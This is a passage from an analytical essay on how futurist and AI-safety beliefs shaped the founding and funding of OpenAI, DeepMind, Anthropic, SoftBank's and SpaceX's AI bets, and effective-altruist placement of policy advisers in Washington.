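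In August 2014, Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". His fear cannot have come from the book, but he could now cite a long argument by an Oxford philosopher, which was much more respectable than a conversation in a cafeteria.

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, was another early reader of *Superintelligence*. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. At the end of the second part he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI and Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic. The acknowledgment is strong evidence of contact because Altman published it before anyone had a reason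 to argue about OpenAI's origins.

Bostrom also warned in the book that competition between AI projects would tempt each of them to neglect safety, and he favoured collaboration. Musk and Altman both praised the book, but they later founded a competing project. Altman gave a reason for competing in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, which later became part of the court record. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He suggested that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This is Vinge's argument from competition, used as a reason to start a new AI project. A month later Altman proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

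### The quarrel with Page and the evidence from the courtroom

Musk describes an argument about AI that he had with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, at Musk's 44th birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015. Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines. He said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

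Page's views were close to those of Kurzweil, whom Google had hired in 2012. Futurist ideas had therefore reached both men, who drew opposite conclusions from them.

Musk made his quarrel with Larry Page the centre of his testimony when his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland, California. The suit, filed in 2024, accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. On 28 April 2026 he told a jury of nine that AI "could kill us all", as Fortune (2026) reported, and offered *The Terminator* as the bad outcome and *Star Trek* as the good one. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'". By Musk's account, Page had said that human extinction would be fine so long as AI survived.

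The argument seems to have happened, since Metz and colleagues interviewed two of the guests. Its role in founding OpenAI is much less certain. The insult in July cannot have caused the plan, because Altman had already proposed the laboratory in May and June and Musk had replied favourably. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as Fortune (2023) summarised it, instead puts a fight between Musk and Page over AI at a birthday party in 2013. If Page used the insult then, Musk's testimony would make sense. Isaacson also reports that the friendship ended when Musk hired the scientist Ilya Sutskever away from Google.

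Musk had an obvious interest in telling the story as he did, because OpenAI's later turn to profit looks worse the more its founding is attributed to fear for humanity. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he wanted to slow the company down to benefit xAI, the rival he launched in 2023, and that nobody had promised OpenAI would remain a nonprofit forever. PBS reported that in cross-examination they asked him about emails, written before OpenAI was founded, on whether a standard for-profit company would be better. Metz and colleagues had already reported that in late 2017 Musk tried to take control of OpenAI, make it commercial and combine it with Tesla. He left when the others refused.

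Altman's testimony also served his own interests, as one would expect from an executive testifying before a jury. He rejected the accusation that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity" and argued that only a for-profit structure could raise the money the company needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

The most useful evidence is therefore what both sides wrote before they fell out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that documents submitted ahead of the trial show the two men agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly and safely than Google and Facebook, which they saw as driven by profit. Fear of AI was a real motive at the start. But the jury had to decide about promises and money, so nobody in court needed to establish where that fear had come from, and witnesses said little about the Singularity Institute or its Summits.

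Musk also testified that he had tried to warn President Obama, but that AI at the time "was not good enough to seem scary smart", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The warning seems to have changed nothing, despite Musk's personal contact with the president. This is consistent with the White House report of October 2016, which told officials that such fears should have little effect on policy.

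### OpenAI's founding remedy

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make money for investors. Musk explained the choice to the jury by asking what the opposite of Google would be and answering, "An open-source non-profit." A nonprofit would have no shareholders pressing it to hurry, and open code would stop a single company from keeping the technology to itself.

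Musk and Altman had accepted the warning in *Superintelligence*, but the measures they chose address a different danger, that a few people will control a powerful AI. They do much less about Bostrom's concern, that nobody will control it. An AI with the wrong goals is no safer when everybody has a copy, and it is harder to recall. Mallaby, who shares many of the safety advocates' concerns, calls open models "ridiculously dangerous" for that reason.

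The remedy was also temporary. When Musk left in early 2018, OpenAI suddenly needed money. Altman ran into Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a conference, and in 2019 Microsoft put $1 billion into a new for-profit company under the nonprofit. Musk told the jury that only he could get Nadella to pick up the phone. That may have been true in OpenAI's first years, but the company made its most important deal, the one with Microsoft, after he left.

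In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". The message reads partly as a tease, since Yudkowsky was by then the best-known critic of companies like Altman's, and Altman had something to gain by telling a critic that he was responsible for Altman's work.

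The two accounts of Thiel's investment nevertheless confirm the part about DeepMind. The part about OpenAI is at most indirectly true. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding, Hassabis then alarmed Musk, and Google's purchase of DeepMind gave Musk and Altman a rival to worry about. Without the introduction to Thiel, OpenAI would have lacked its main reason to exist in 2015. But "more than anyone else" can't be right, because it was Hinton's network that set off the bidding in the field.

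### Tallinn and the founding of Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, is the clearest example of an investor who came into AI because of the danger. He was a sceptic until March 2009, when he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) reports that he then became an early supporter and board member of DeepMind, though his fund joined after the first round and ended up with only about 1% of the company. He put more than $100 million into over a hundred start-ups. Tallinn, who wanted AI to be safer, has also given MIRI $1,631,447. That is within $5,000 of the Thiel Foundation's total, although Thiel wanted AI sooner.

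Tallinn said his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". On this view, a company with a careful investor needs fewer careless ones and will listen when the careful one asks it to slow down. He met Dario Amodei through MIRI and offered to fund safety research at OpenAI, where Amodei led work on language models, but he put no money into the company.

Amodei thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. He and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, according to Metz and colleagues, and left when they failed. In 2021 a group of about fifteen founded Anthropic, intending to build AI under very tight controls. It became a public benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Singularity University's. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million. He declined a board seat and argued for Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy.

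Tallinn had mixed feelings even then. He said that a company devoted to safety was good, but that "this is proliferation", because one more competitor could speed up the race. By 2023 he thought his plan had failed. The AI companies he had funded did not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, although their leaders privately worried about the technology. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions.

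The plan also had a financial weakness. Careful investors can displace careless ones only if a company needs a limited amount of money, and AI companies keep finding uses for more. Two years after its founding, Anthropic accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, about 48 times the size of Tallinn's round. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading companies, and credited it with holding back its chatbot Claude to work on safety. But such a delay depends on the company's goodwill, because an investor who supplied a small part of the money has little power to insist on one.

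The founders of all three companies reasoned in much the same way. They believed that AGI was coming whatever anyone did, that it would be disastrous if careless people built it first, and that they were more careful than the others, so they should build it. Each new company makes the belief that AGI is coming a little truer, because it adds another group of able people working as fast as they can. The founders of the next company can then find fault with the last one. Mallaby calls the result "a competitive safety thing".

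The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which hardly any founder is well placed to judge. That premise is also irrelevant if nobody yet knows how to control such a machine, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2008. The companies adopted the safety advocates' sense of danger and urgency but not their advice to stop.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly led AI ethics research at Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres think these connections explain why companies are trying to build AGI. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists in this sense look forward to humans and their machines spreading through space, and longtermists treat the welfare of the far future as a moral priority. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much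 of the pursuit of AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal.

The paper also makes an engineering argument, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is for. A system that is supposed to do everything has "undefined" applications, so nobody can write a complete set of tests for it, and "safe AGI" is an empty promise. A reader can accept this argument without accepting any of the paper's historical claims. Bostrom, whose outlook Gebru and Torres reject, reaches a similar conclusion about testing through a different argument.

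*TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry by Torres, makes the strongest causal claim. It says that the race between DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others "emerged out of" a movement that dates from the early 1990s and has been enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015.

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, gives a different account in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He focuses less on where the ideas came from than on how they benefit people who are already rich. If technology will save the world, then growing a technology company is a moral duty, and complicated political problems become problems that engineers can solve. On this view, billionaires adopt futurism because it flatters them, and it can be useful to them even if it didn't motivate them in the first place.

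### Does the thesis explain the race?

Gebru and Torres get much of the history right. Thiel, Tallinn, Legg and Yudkowsky were all close to the transhumanist movement or in it, and without their connections DeepMind would have had great trouble starting. Even the link with eugenics has a basis, since Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was a prominent eugenicist. But people can adopt an idea without sharing the motives of those who first held it. Legg went back to university because of a forecast about computers. To trace his decision to eugenics, Gebru and Torres would have to show that eugenic values affected it, and a common origin three steps back does not show that.

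The date Torres gives is also awkward, as by 2015 Google had already paid $44 million for Hinton's group and at least $600 million for DeepMind. Some of the movement's popularity since then must result from progress in AI, because people who see machines rapidly improve become more willing to listen to those who predicted it.

Members of the supposed bundle also want different things. In September 2025 Thiel told an audience in San Francisco that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples, according to recordings that Gizmodo described. Thiel had previously given Yudkowsky's institute $1.6 million.

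| Person | Connection with singularity circles | Position on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founded the Singularity Institute | Stop building it |
| Jaan Tallinn | Persuaded by Yudkowsky; funded DeepMind and Anthropic | Governments should cap the computing power used to train new models |
| Elon Musk | Alarmed by Hassabis; funded DeepMind and OpenAI | Signed the 2023 call for a pause and launched xAI in the same year |
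| Shane Legg | Took up AI research after reading Kurzweil | Build it, with a 70% chance (his 2023 estimate) of solving alignment by 2028 |
| Peter Thiel | Co-founded the Summit; funded the institute and DeepMind | Opposes those who want to stop it |

An ideology does not explain either policy if it leads one person to demand a halt and another to compare him with the Antichrist. Gebru and Torres could fairly reply that all five people believe superhuman AI is possible and would decide humanity's future, and disagree only about how to get there. Even MIRI hopes for superintelligence eventually. This reply supports the claim that the movement made AGI seem a worthwhile goal, but not the claim that matters most to a regulator, that these beliefs predict whether someone will support or oppose a law.

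Three other motives could have produced the same companies. The most obvious is profit, which explains the years since Microsoft's investment well but the companies' beginnings poorly. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that companies like OpenAI revived interest in AGI in the 2010s and that the term later became "central to their marketing efforts". But Legg had come up with the term in 2002, and DeepMind was using it to raise money in 2010, when it put most investors off.

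Scientific ambition explains the early years better. Hassabis had been thinking about intelligence since he was a child playing chess, and he sold DeepMind partly because he disliked spending time raising money. Mounk and Mallaby discussed a remark by Hinton, which recalls the atomic bomb, that scientists cannot resist the thrill of discovery even when they fear the consequences. Hinton's own career supports this explanation, since he worked on neural networks for decades without expecting human-level AI soon or hoping for a singularity. Mallaby offers a more general explanation, that people have always accepted the risks of new technology in exchange for its benefits, and that the founders of AI companies are "an enlarged version of all of us".

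The influence of science fiction is harder to separate from that of futurism, because the futurists read it too. DeepMind's founders took part of the company's name from Deep Thought, the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and Musk used a well-known film and television series to describe the stakes to a jury. Someone who grew up with such stories might have wanted to build thinking machines without ever hearing of the extropians. But Yudkowsky's circle could also introduce a founder to an investor with £1.4 million.

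The balance between these motives changed over time. In 2010 there was little profit in AGI and most scientists thought it a foolish aim, so funding it took unusual beliefs, and people who held them could meet in singularity circles. By 2019 a company like Microsoft could invest for commercial reasons alone. Becker's version fits this later period, when the ideas justified investments that would have been made anyway.

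### The defenders' replies

Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* asks whether the label tells anyone anything, and describes the beliefs it covers as loosely connected. The objection is about whether the category helps with prediction, as a diagnosis helps a doctor predict what will happen to a patient. Thiel and Tallinn show that calling a billionaire a "TESCREAList" doesn't predict his donations or politics, though knowing that he expects AI to kill everyone predicts a good deal.

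James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscientist, replied from the left in 2023. They compared the attack to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that socialists and feminists have had their own futurist movements. The association's history supports them, since its members were never all libertarians from California. Their reply is weaker against a narrower claim about who funded AI companies, because left-wing transhumanists did not fund DeepMind.

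Safety advocates also argue that somebody would have built AGI anyway, and that their movement at least ensured that some of the builders were worried. Tallinn denies that AI would have come much more slowly without his investments, though he accepts that people may fairly ask why he made them. Hinton's auction gives this defence some support, because by the end of 2012 three large companies had bid tens of millions of dollars for three researchers without any prompting from philosophers.

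If the industry would have developed at nearly the same speed without Yudkowsky, Tallinn and the Summits, they deserve little blame for the race. But then the safety-minded companies they helped to start also lose their main excuse for joining it. Anthropic's founders could leave OpenAI, raise money and reach the front of the field only because a handful of people can make a difference. The same must then be true of the handful who met in Thiel's living room in 2010, when the field was far smaller and one investor supplied most of the money.

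## Belief in superintelligence and the flow of investment

DeepMind raised £2 million to get started, most of it from Thiel. By October 2026 the Japanese technology group SoftBank had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI alone. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, has talked about machines smarter than people for a decade, but it is harder to tell how much that belief drives investment across whole markets than it is for a few early cheques. People who need to raise billions have reason to describe the future in grand terms whether or not they believe it, and those who supply the money may want an ordinary return, such as interest on a bond.

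### Masayoshi Son's thirty-year vision

In 2016 SoftBank bought ARM, the British company whose designs are in most mobile phone chips, for about $32 billion. That October, Son was telling audiences that the singularity would reset the balance of human existence (VentureBeat, 2017). In the same month SoftBank announced plans for the Vision Fund, through which it aimed to invest $100 billion in technology companies.

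At a trade show in Barcelona on 27 February 2017, Son predicted that computers would reach an IQ of 10,000 within thirty years. The Japan Times (2017) quoted him as insisting that he really believed this and saying that the growth in computing ability was "why I acquired ARM". The trade publication Total Telecom reported that he also gave this belief as his reason for launching the fund.

The IQ figure of 10,000 means very little, because IQ compares a person with the rest of the population. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15 points, so a score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average. Son's date is more informative. Thirty years from 2017 is 2047, close to Kurzweil's mid-2040s forecast for the singularity, and Son used that word himself. This suggests that he had encountered futurist ideas, though it does not show where.

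Some evidence suggests that Son was sincere. In December 2016 he set up a foundation for gifted young people, which according to his Tokyo Forum profile was to support those who will create the future "in the coming age of Singularity". The charity raises no money for SoftBank. He has also kept to the theme for years. In June 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders that AI ten thousand times smarter than humans would arrive within ten years, bringing his date forward from 2047 to 2034.

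The timing of the Barcelona speech suggests another motive. Fortune (2017) pointed out that Son was raising the Vision Fund as he spoke. The Kurzweil Library's *Billionaire Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son plans to invest in singularity* (2017) quotes him saying that his belief was why he was "in a hurry — to aggregate the cash, to invest". SoftBank announced the fund's first major close three months after the speech, and the total came to more than $97 billion. The largest backer was Saudi Arabia, which wanted to depend less on oil and so had a reason to invest in technology companies whether or not it believed in a singularity.

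It is also hard to find a decision that the belief explains. Son used it to justify the chip designer ARM, a $100 billion fund and OneWeb, a satellite internet company in which SoftBank had invested $1 billion, so it cannot explain why he chose one investment over another. ARM also had an ordinary business case. Reuters (2017) reported that Son expected it to deliver about a trillion chips for internet-connected devices over twenty years, and these would earn money even if none of them ever became intelligent.

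The Vision Fund's later choices fit the Barcelona speech even less well. SoftBank and the fund put billions into WeWork, which rented out office space. In early 2019 the fund sold its entire stake in Nvidia, whose chips have since been used to train most of the world's advanced AI systems.

SoftBank first invested in OpenAI in autumn 2024, eight years after Son began to talk about the singularity and almost two years after the launch of ChatGPT. By then OpenAI had millions of paying subscribers. SoftBank's spending then grew quickly. 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese business news report, lists three payments of $10 billion each in April, July and October 2026, which brought SoftBank's stake to about 13%. OpenAI's customers and visible progress thus seem to have determined when Son invested. His belief in the singularity may better explain how much he invested, because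 few investors would put so much money into one company that still needed outside funding.

Much of that money came from people who did not need to share the belief. SoftBank covered the October payment by selling bonds in foreign currencies. Bondholders receive fixed interest and need to believe only that SoftBank will be able to pay it. Shareholders carry more of the risk. Kageyama (2026) reported in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* that SoftBank announced a loss of 1.1 trillion yen ($7 billion) on 10 November for the three months to September. Its shares had lost about a third of their value in a year, although they rose nearly 14% that day before the results came out.

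### Google hires Kurzweil

Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012 as a director of engineering, to work on machine learning and language. Kurzweil says he had asked Larry Page to invest in a company he wanted to start, and that Page persuaded him to do the work at Google instead. Fisher and Severini give Kurzweil's title at Google as "AI Visionary".

No futurist was better placed than Kurzweil to influence a rich company, but Google was already spending on AI when he arrived. Larry Page had called AI the ultimate version of Google in a 2000 interview, and the company's engineers had started Google Brain, a neural network project, in 2011. Google also had a commercial reason to want software that understood language, because its business depended on answering search queries. Kurzweil had built reading machines and worked on speech recognition for decades, so an employer could value his skills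 and ignore his views on the future of the universe.

Google bought Hinton's group at about the time it hired Kurzweil, and it bought DeepMind just over a year later. No published account appears to credit Kurzweil with either purchase. His appointment shows that Page was comfortable with futurists, but the case that it changed where Google invested is weak.

### Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything*

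In March 2021 Sam Altman published an essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. OpenAI had received its first billion dollars from Microsoft but had little revenue. Altman predicted that computer programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and in later decades would do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries. Goods would become cheaper as machines took over the work. He asked readers to imagine the price of housing, education and food halving every two years for decades. At that rate, a $400,000 house would cost about $390 after twenty years.

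The essay proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and on the value of privately owned land. The government would divide the proceeds among all adults. Altman calculated that after ten years each would receive about $13,500 a year. He assumed that American companies would double in value over the decade, as they had on average each decade for a century, whereas a quantity that follows Moore's Law doubles five times in a decade and grows 32-fold. He was presumably being cautious, and he acknowledged that the payments could be much larger if AI sped up growth, but his calculation did not depend on a technological revolution.

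The tax proposed in Altman's essay would fall on Microsoft and eventually on OpenAI itself, which would make the essay an odd way to raise money. This is some evidence that Altman was sincere, though proposing a tax that Congress is unlikely to pass carries little risk for a chief executive. The essay also made his company sound like the most important in the world. There is no sign that it led to any investment. Microsoft first invested two years before the essay appeared, and made its much larger commitment in January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's sudden success.

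### What SpaceX told buyers of its shares

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. SpaceX first sold shares to the public on 12 June, raising $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). American law lets investors sue over false statements in a prospectus, so lawyers check one much more carefully than a conference speech. A prospectus is therefore a useful source for what a company is willing to commit itself to saying about the future of AI.

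SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it believes AI is "rapidly converging toward AGI". It argued that the value of AGI will come from making "limitless duplicates of human-like intelligence". Running the copies would take enormous computing power, which SpaceX plans to supply from data centres on Earth and later from satellites. The company also expects the industry to move towards AI that improves itself with little human involvement, the feedback loop that I. J. Good described. This would also use a great deal of computing, which gives SpaceX another reason to expect strong sales.

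| Part of SpaceX | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit or loss, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Market it says it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion | $0.37 trillion |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink internet) | $11.4 billion | +$4.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| AI (including the social network X) | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion | $26.5 trillion |

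AI brought in 17% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, took 61% of its capital spending and makes up 93% of its claimed market. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reported that the company was marketing itself to investors as an AI company. Most of the claimed market, $22.7 trillion, consists of AI applications for businesses. That is roughly three-quarters of the annual output of the United States, and software could hardly earn so much unless it did a large share of the work that companies now pay people to do. Most of the claimed market therefore depends on the forecast of AGI, which takes up only a few sentences.

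Maréchal (2026), a critic of the industry, argues in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that the pitch to investors depends on AGI or superintelligence, which Maréchal describes as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". Maréchal is right that the forecast is important, but in its prospectus SpaceX promises something more modest from its AI business, unlimited copies of roughly human ability. Maréchal also connects Musk's phrase "the light of consciousness" with AI, whereas the prospectus uses it for the spread of life beyond Earth. Musk was much bolder on stage at the World Economic Forum earlier in 2026, where he predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined within five years. The difference between his speech and the filing suggests that legal liability makes forecasts more cautious.

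SpaceX also warned buyers that several of its plans, including computing in orbit, rely on "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist". A shareholder group later complained to the regulator that the company had left out the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger. The departures would have mattered to investors who bought the shares because they expected AGI.

It is harder to tell how many people bought the shares for that reason. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) attributed the offering's appeal to expected growth and "investor servility to Musk". SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and sought a valuation of $1.75 trillion. A mature company worth 25 times its annual profit would have to earn $70 billion a year to justify that valuation, so buyers must have expected enormous growth. Some may have expected it from Starlink, whose segment grew by half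 in 2025. Others may have trusted Musk, or hoped to sell at a higher price within a week.

Investors' reasons for investing matter less once a company has their money. According to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), Musk was to hold about 83.6% of the votes after the sale, so he can spend shareholders' money on AI even if they invested because of the rockets. SoftBank's bondholders are in a similar position with Son. Someone with strong beliefs and firm control of a company can direct far more money than fellow believers alone would provide.

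### Customers, rivals and measured progress

Customer demand is the most obvious alternative explanation for the boom, since talk of the singularity could not by itself produce earnings as large as Nvidia's. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year earlier (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). About 93% of it came from data centres. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue.

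Nvidia's revenue from chip sales is an investment by the buyers, so its results show that companies are investing heavily in AI, but not why. SpaceX's biggest AI contract is also hard to interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times what SpaceX's whole AI business earned in 2025. But Anthropic has raised billions from investors, so some of the payments may come from their money rather than from customers. Either side can also cancel at 90 days' notice after the first three months. Finding out how much of the boom rests on demand requires tracing the spending back to people who pay for AI because it is useful to them now.

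In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used national accounts to estimate that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, although the boom is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history. The effect is small because most of the money is spent on imports. If an American company buys a $30,000 chip from abroad, statisticians add $30,000 for investment and subtract $30,000 for imports, so GDP stays the same. Including the effect of the rising stock market brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman called the evidence that AI has made the economy more productive "debatable and not large".

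Investors are therefore paying mostly for benefits that have yet to appear in national statistics. Belief in superintelligence could explain this, but a company might also build early if it expected AI to become only as useful as spreadsheets or search engines.

Competition is another explanation for AI investment, and it requires little belief in superintelligence. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI puts companies under pressure to develop it first. But a search company whose managers think superintelligence is nonsense may still spend heavily because it fears losing users to a rival's chatbot. From the outside, it looks identical to a company that believes in superintelligence. The two would behave differently if their competitors all slowed down, since the fearful company could then ease off, while the believing company would see a chance to get ahead. Nobody has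 yet been able to observe this because the competitors have not slowed down.

Investors in 2026 also have evidence that Son lacked in 2017. A fund manager who has never heard of Kurzweil can extend METR's trend line for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. As these measurements improve, futurists can claim less credit for money that investors commit after seeing them.

### Does belief matter less once customers pay?

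Belief should matter most when a company has nothing to sell, because its investors have only a forecast to go on, while later investors can look at sales. DeepMind in 2010 fits this well, since it had no product and hardly anyone except Thiel would back it. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI also fit, because they grew once OpenAI had something to sell.

Son fits this idea only in part. He expressed his belief most publicly in 2016 and 2017, when it led to no investment in OpenAI, and he made his largest bet on superintelligence after the customers had arrived. Google's hiring of Kurzweil is a poor test of the idea, because the company earned enough from advertising to employ a visionary whether or not his work made money. The timing of Altman's essay fits, since it appeared before OpenAI had much revenue, but nobody has shown that it persuaded an investor.

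SpaceX is the clearest example of a company that had revenue but still needed grand forecasts. It had $18.7 billion in revenue and a successful internet business, but its revenue could not support the price it was asking. It attributed 93% of its potential market to AI, where it was losing money.

Belief can affect investment in a company of any age if its price is far above what present sales justify. Forecasts account for nearly all of a new company's price, but they may involve more money at a large company even if they account for only a small part of its price. If belief in AGI was responsible for just 1% of the money SpaceX raised in June 2026, that would be $750 million, several hundred times what Thiel and his firm invested in DeepMind. Nobody knows the true percentage, and even the buyers might struggle to estimate it.

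## How safety-focused communities reached governments

A few donors paid for people who would advise governments to restrain AI companies, while SoftBank and other investors were putting tens of billions of dollars into those companies. The donors' money first supported research, then posts at Washington think tanks, and from 2022 the salaries of advisers inside Congress and federal agencies. Many of the people involved came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose where giving and work do the most good. Much of the movement had concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of a donor's money.

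### The donors

The largest donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to AI safety research, security and recruitment at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

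The funder's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. The funder also makes grants faster than it used to. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute twelve days after first speaking to the funder. The head of the programme says grants are faster because the forecast has changed, and AI that transforms society may now arrive within a few years. That forecast is based on the progress of the models, the spread of AI agents that write code and the revenue of the leading companies, evidence that investors also cite when they buy shares in those companies.

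*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on an effective altruist forum, lists donors to AI safety. Its estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion from nine funders, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving's share falls from roughly 70% of the total in 2025 to 56% in 2026. The bulletin estimates $250 million from a newcomer, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn's fund, once among the most important in the field, expects to give about $30 million.

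These sums are large for a charitable cause but small for the AI industry. Each of SoftBank's three payments to OpenAI in 2026 was more than five times what all nine funders together expected to give that year. Safety advocates could never outspend the companies, but they could afford government advisers, who cost far less than data centres.

### From think tanks to Senate offices

Open Philanthropy began by funding research posts. It gave $55 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) before the centre opened in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later oversaw technology policy in the Biden White House and then became chief executive of RAND, a think tank that has advised the American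 government since the 1940s. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million to study the risks of AI and biotechnology.

Matheny told a meeting at RAND that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. At the end of the month, Biden signed an order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Matheny knew about the order in advance, which is good evidence of access, but "informed" could mean anything from drafting a clause to supplying a footnote. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

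The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy started with a $2.9 million grant in 2022, places advisers directly in government. It funds fellows for one to two years to work full-time for a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank, on salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work for the government in this way. *Senior Program Associate*, a Horizon job notice from early 2026, lists more than 80 fellows since 2022 and 35 more for 2026. TechCongress, an older programme that sends technologists only to Congress, placed 15 that year, according to its *Where They're Serving* (2026).

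At those salaries, the 35 fellows of 2026 cost very roughly $3 million to $7 million a year, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving planned to spend on AI safety. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. These 15 offices were a small share of the 535 in Congress, but in 2023 they included those of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation.

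The fellows' influence is harder to show. Young's office said its fellow worked on biotechnology and had little to do with AI. A fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee, whom the committee later hired, worked largely on the law that subsidises American chip factories. The most suggestive case is Jim Banks, a Republican senator who hosted a fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. Many effective altruists favour restricting chip exports, but so do many Republicans who worry about China. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Congress left the measure out of the defence bill that was supposed to include it.

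Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, that host offices direct the fellows' work and that it does not select for belief in catastrophic risk. Some fellows have published essays against that belief. But Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy’s interests in global catastrophic risks", while also welcoming ideological diversity. Horizon has since dropped the wording from its fellowship page. Supporters and critics agree that senators accept the fellows because Congress has very few staff who understand the technology. A senator who asks for a free AI adviser is already interested in AI, so that interest may explain a later bill from the office as much as the adviser does.

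### How the field forms its beliefs

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton asked how people in AI safety come to share a view of AI. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. The researchers traced the origins of the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, then analysed four sites where members of the field learn and produce them.

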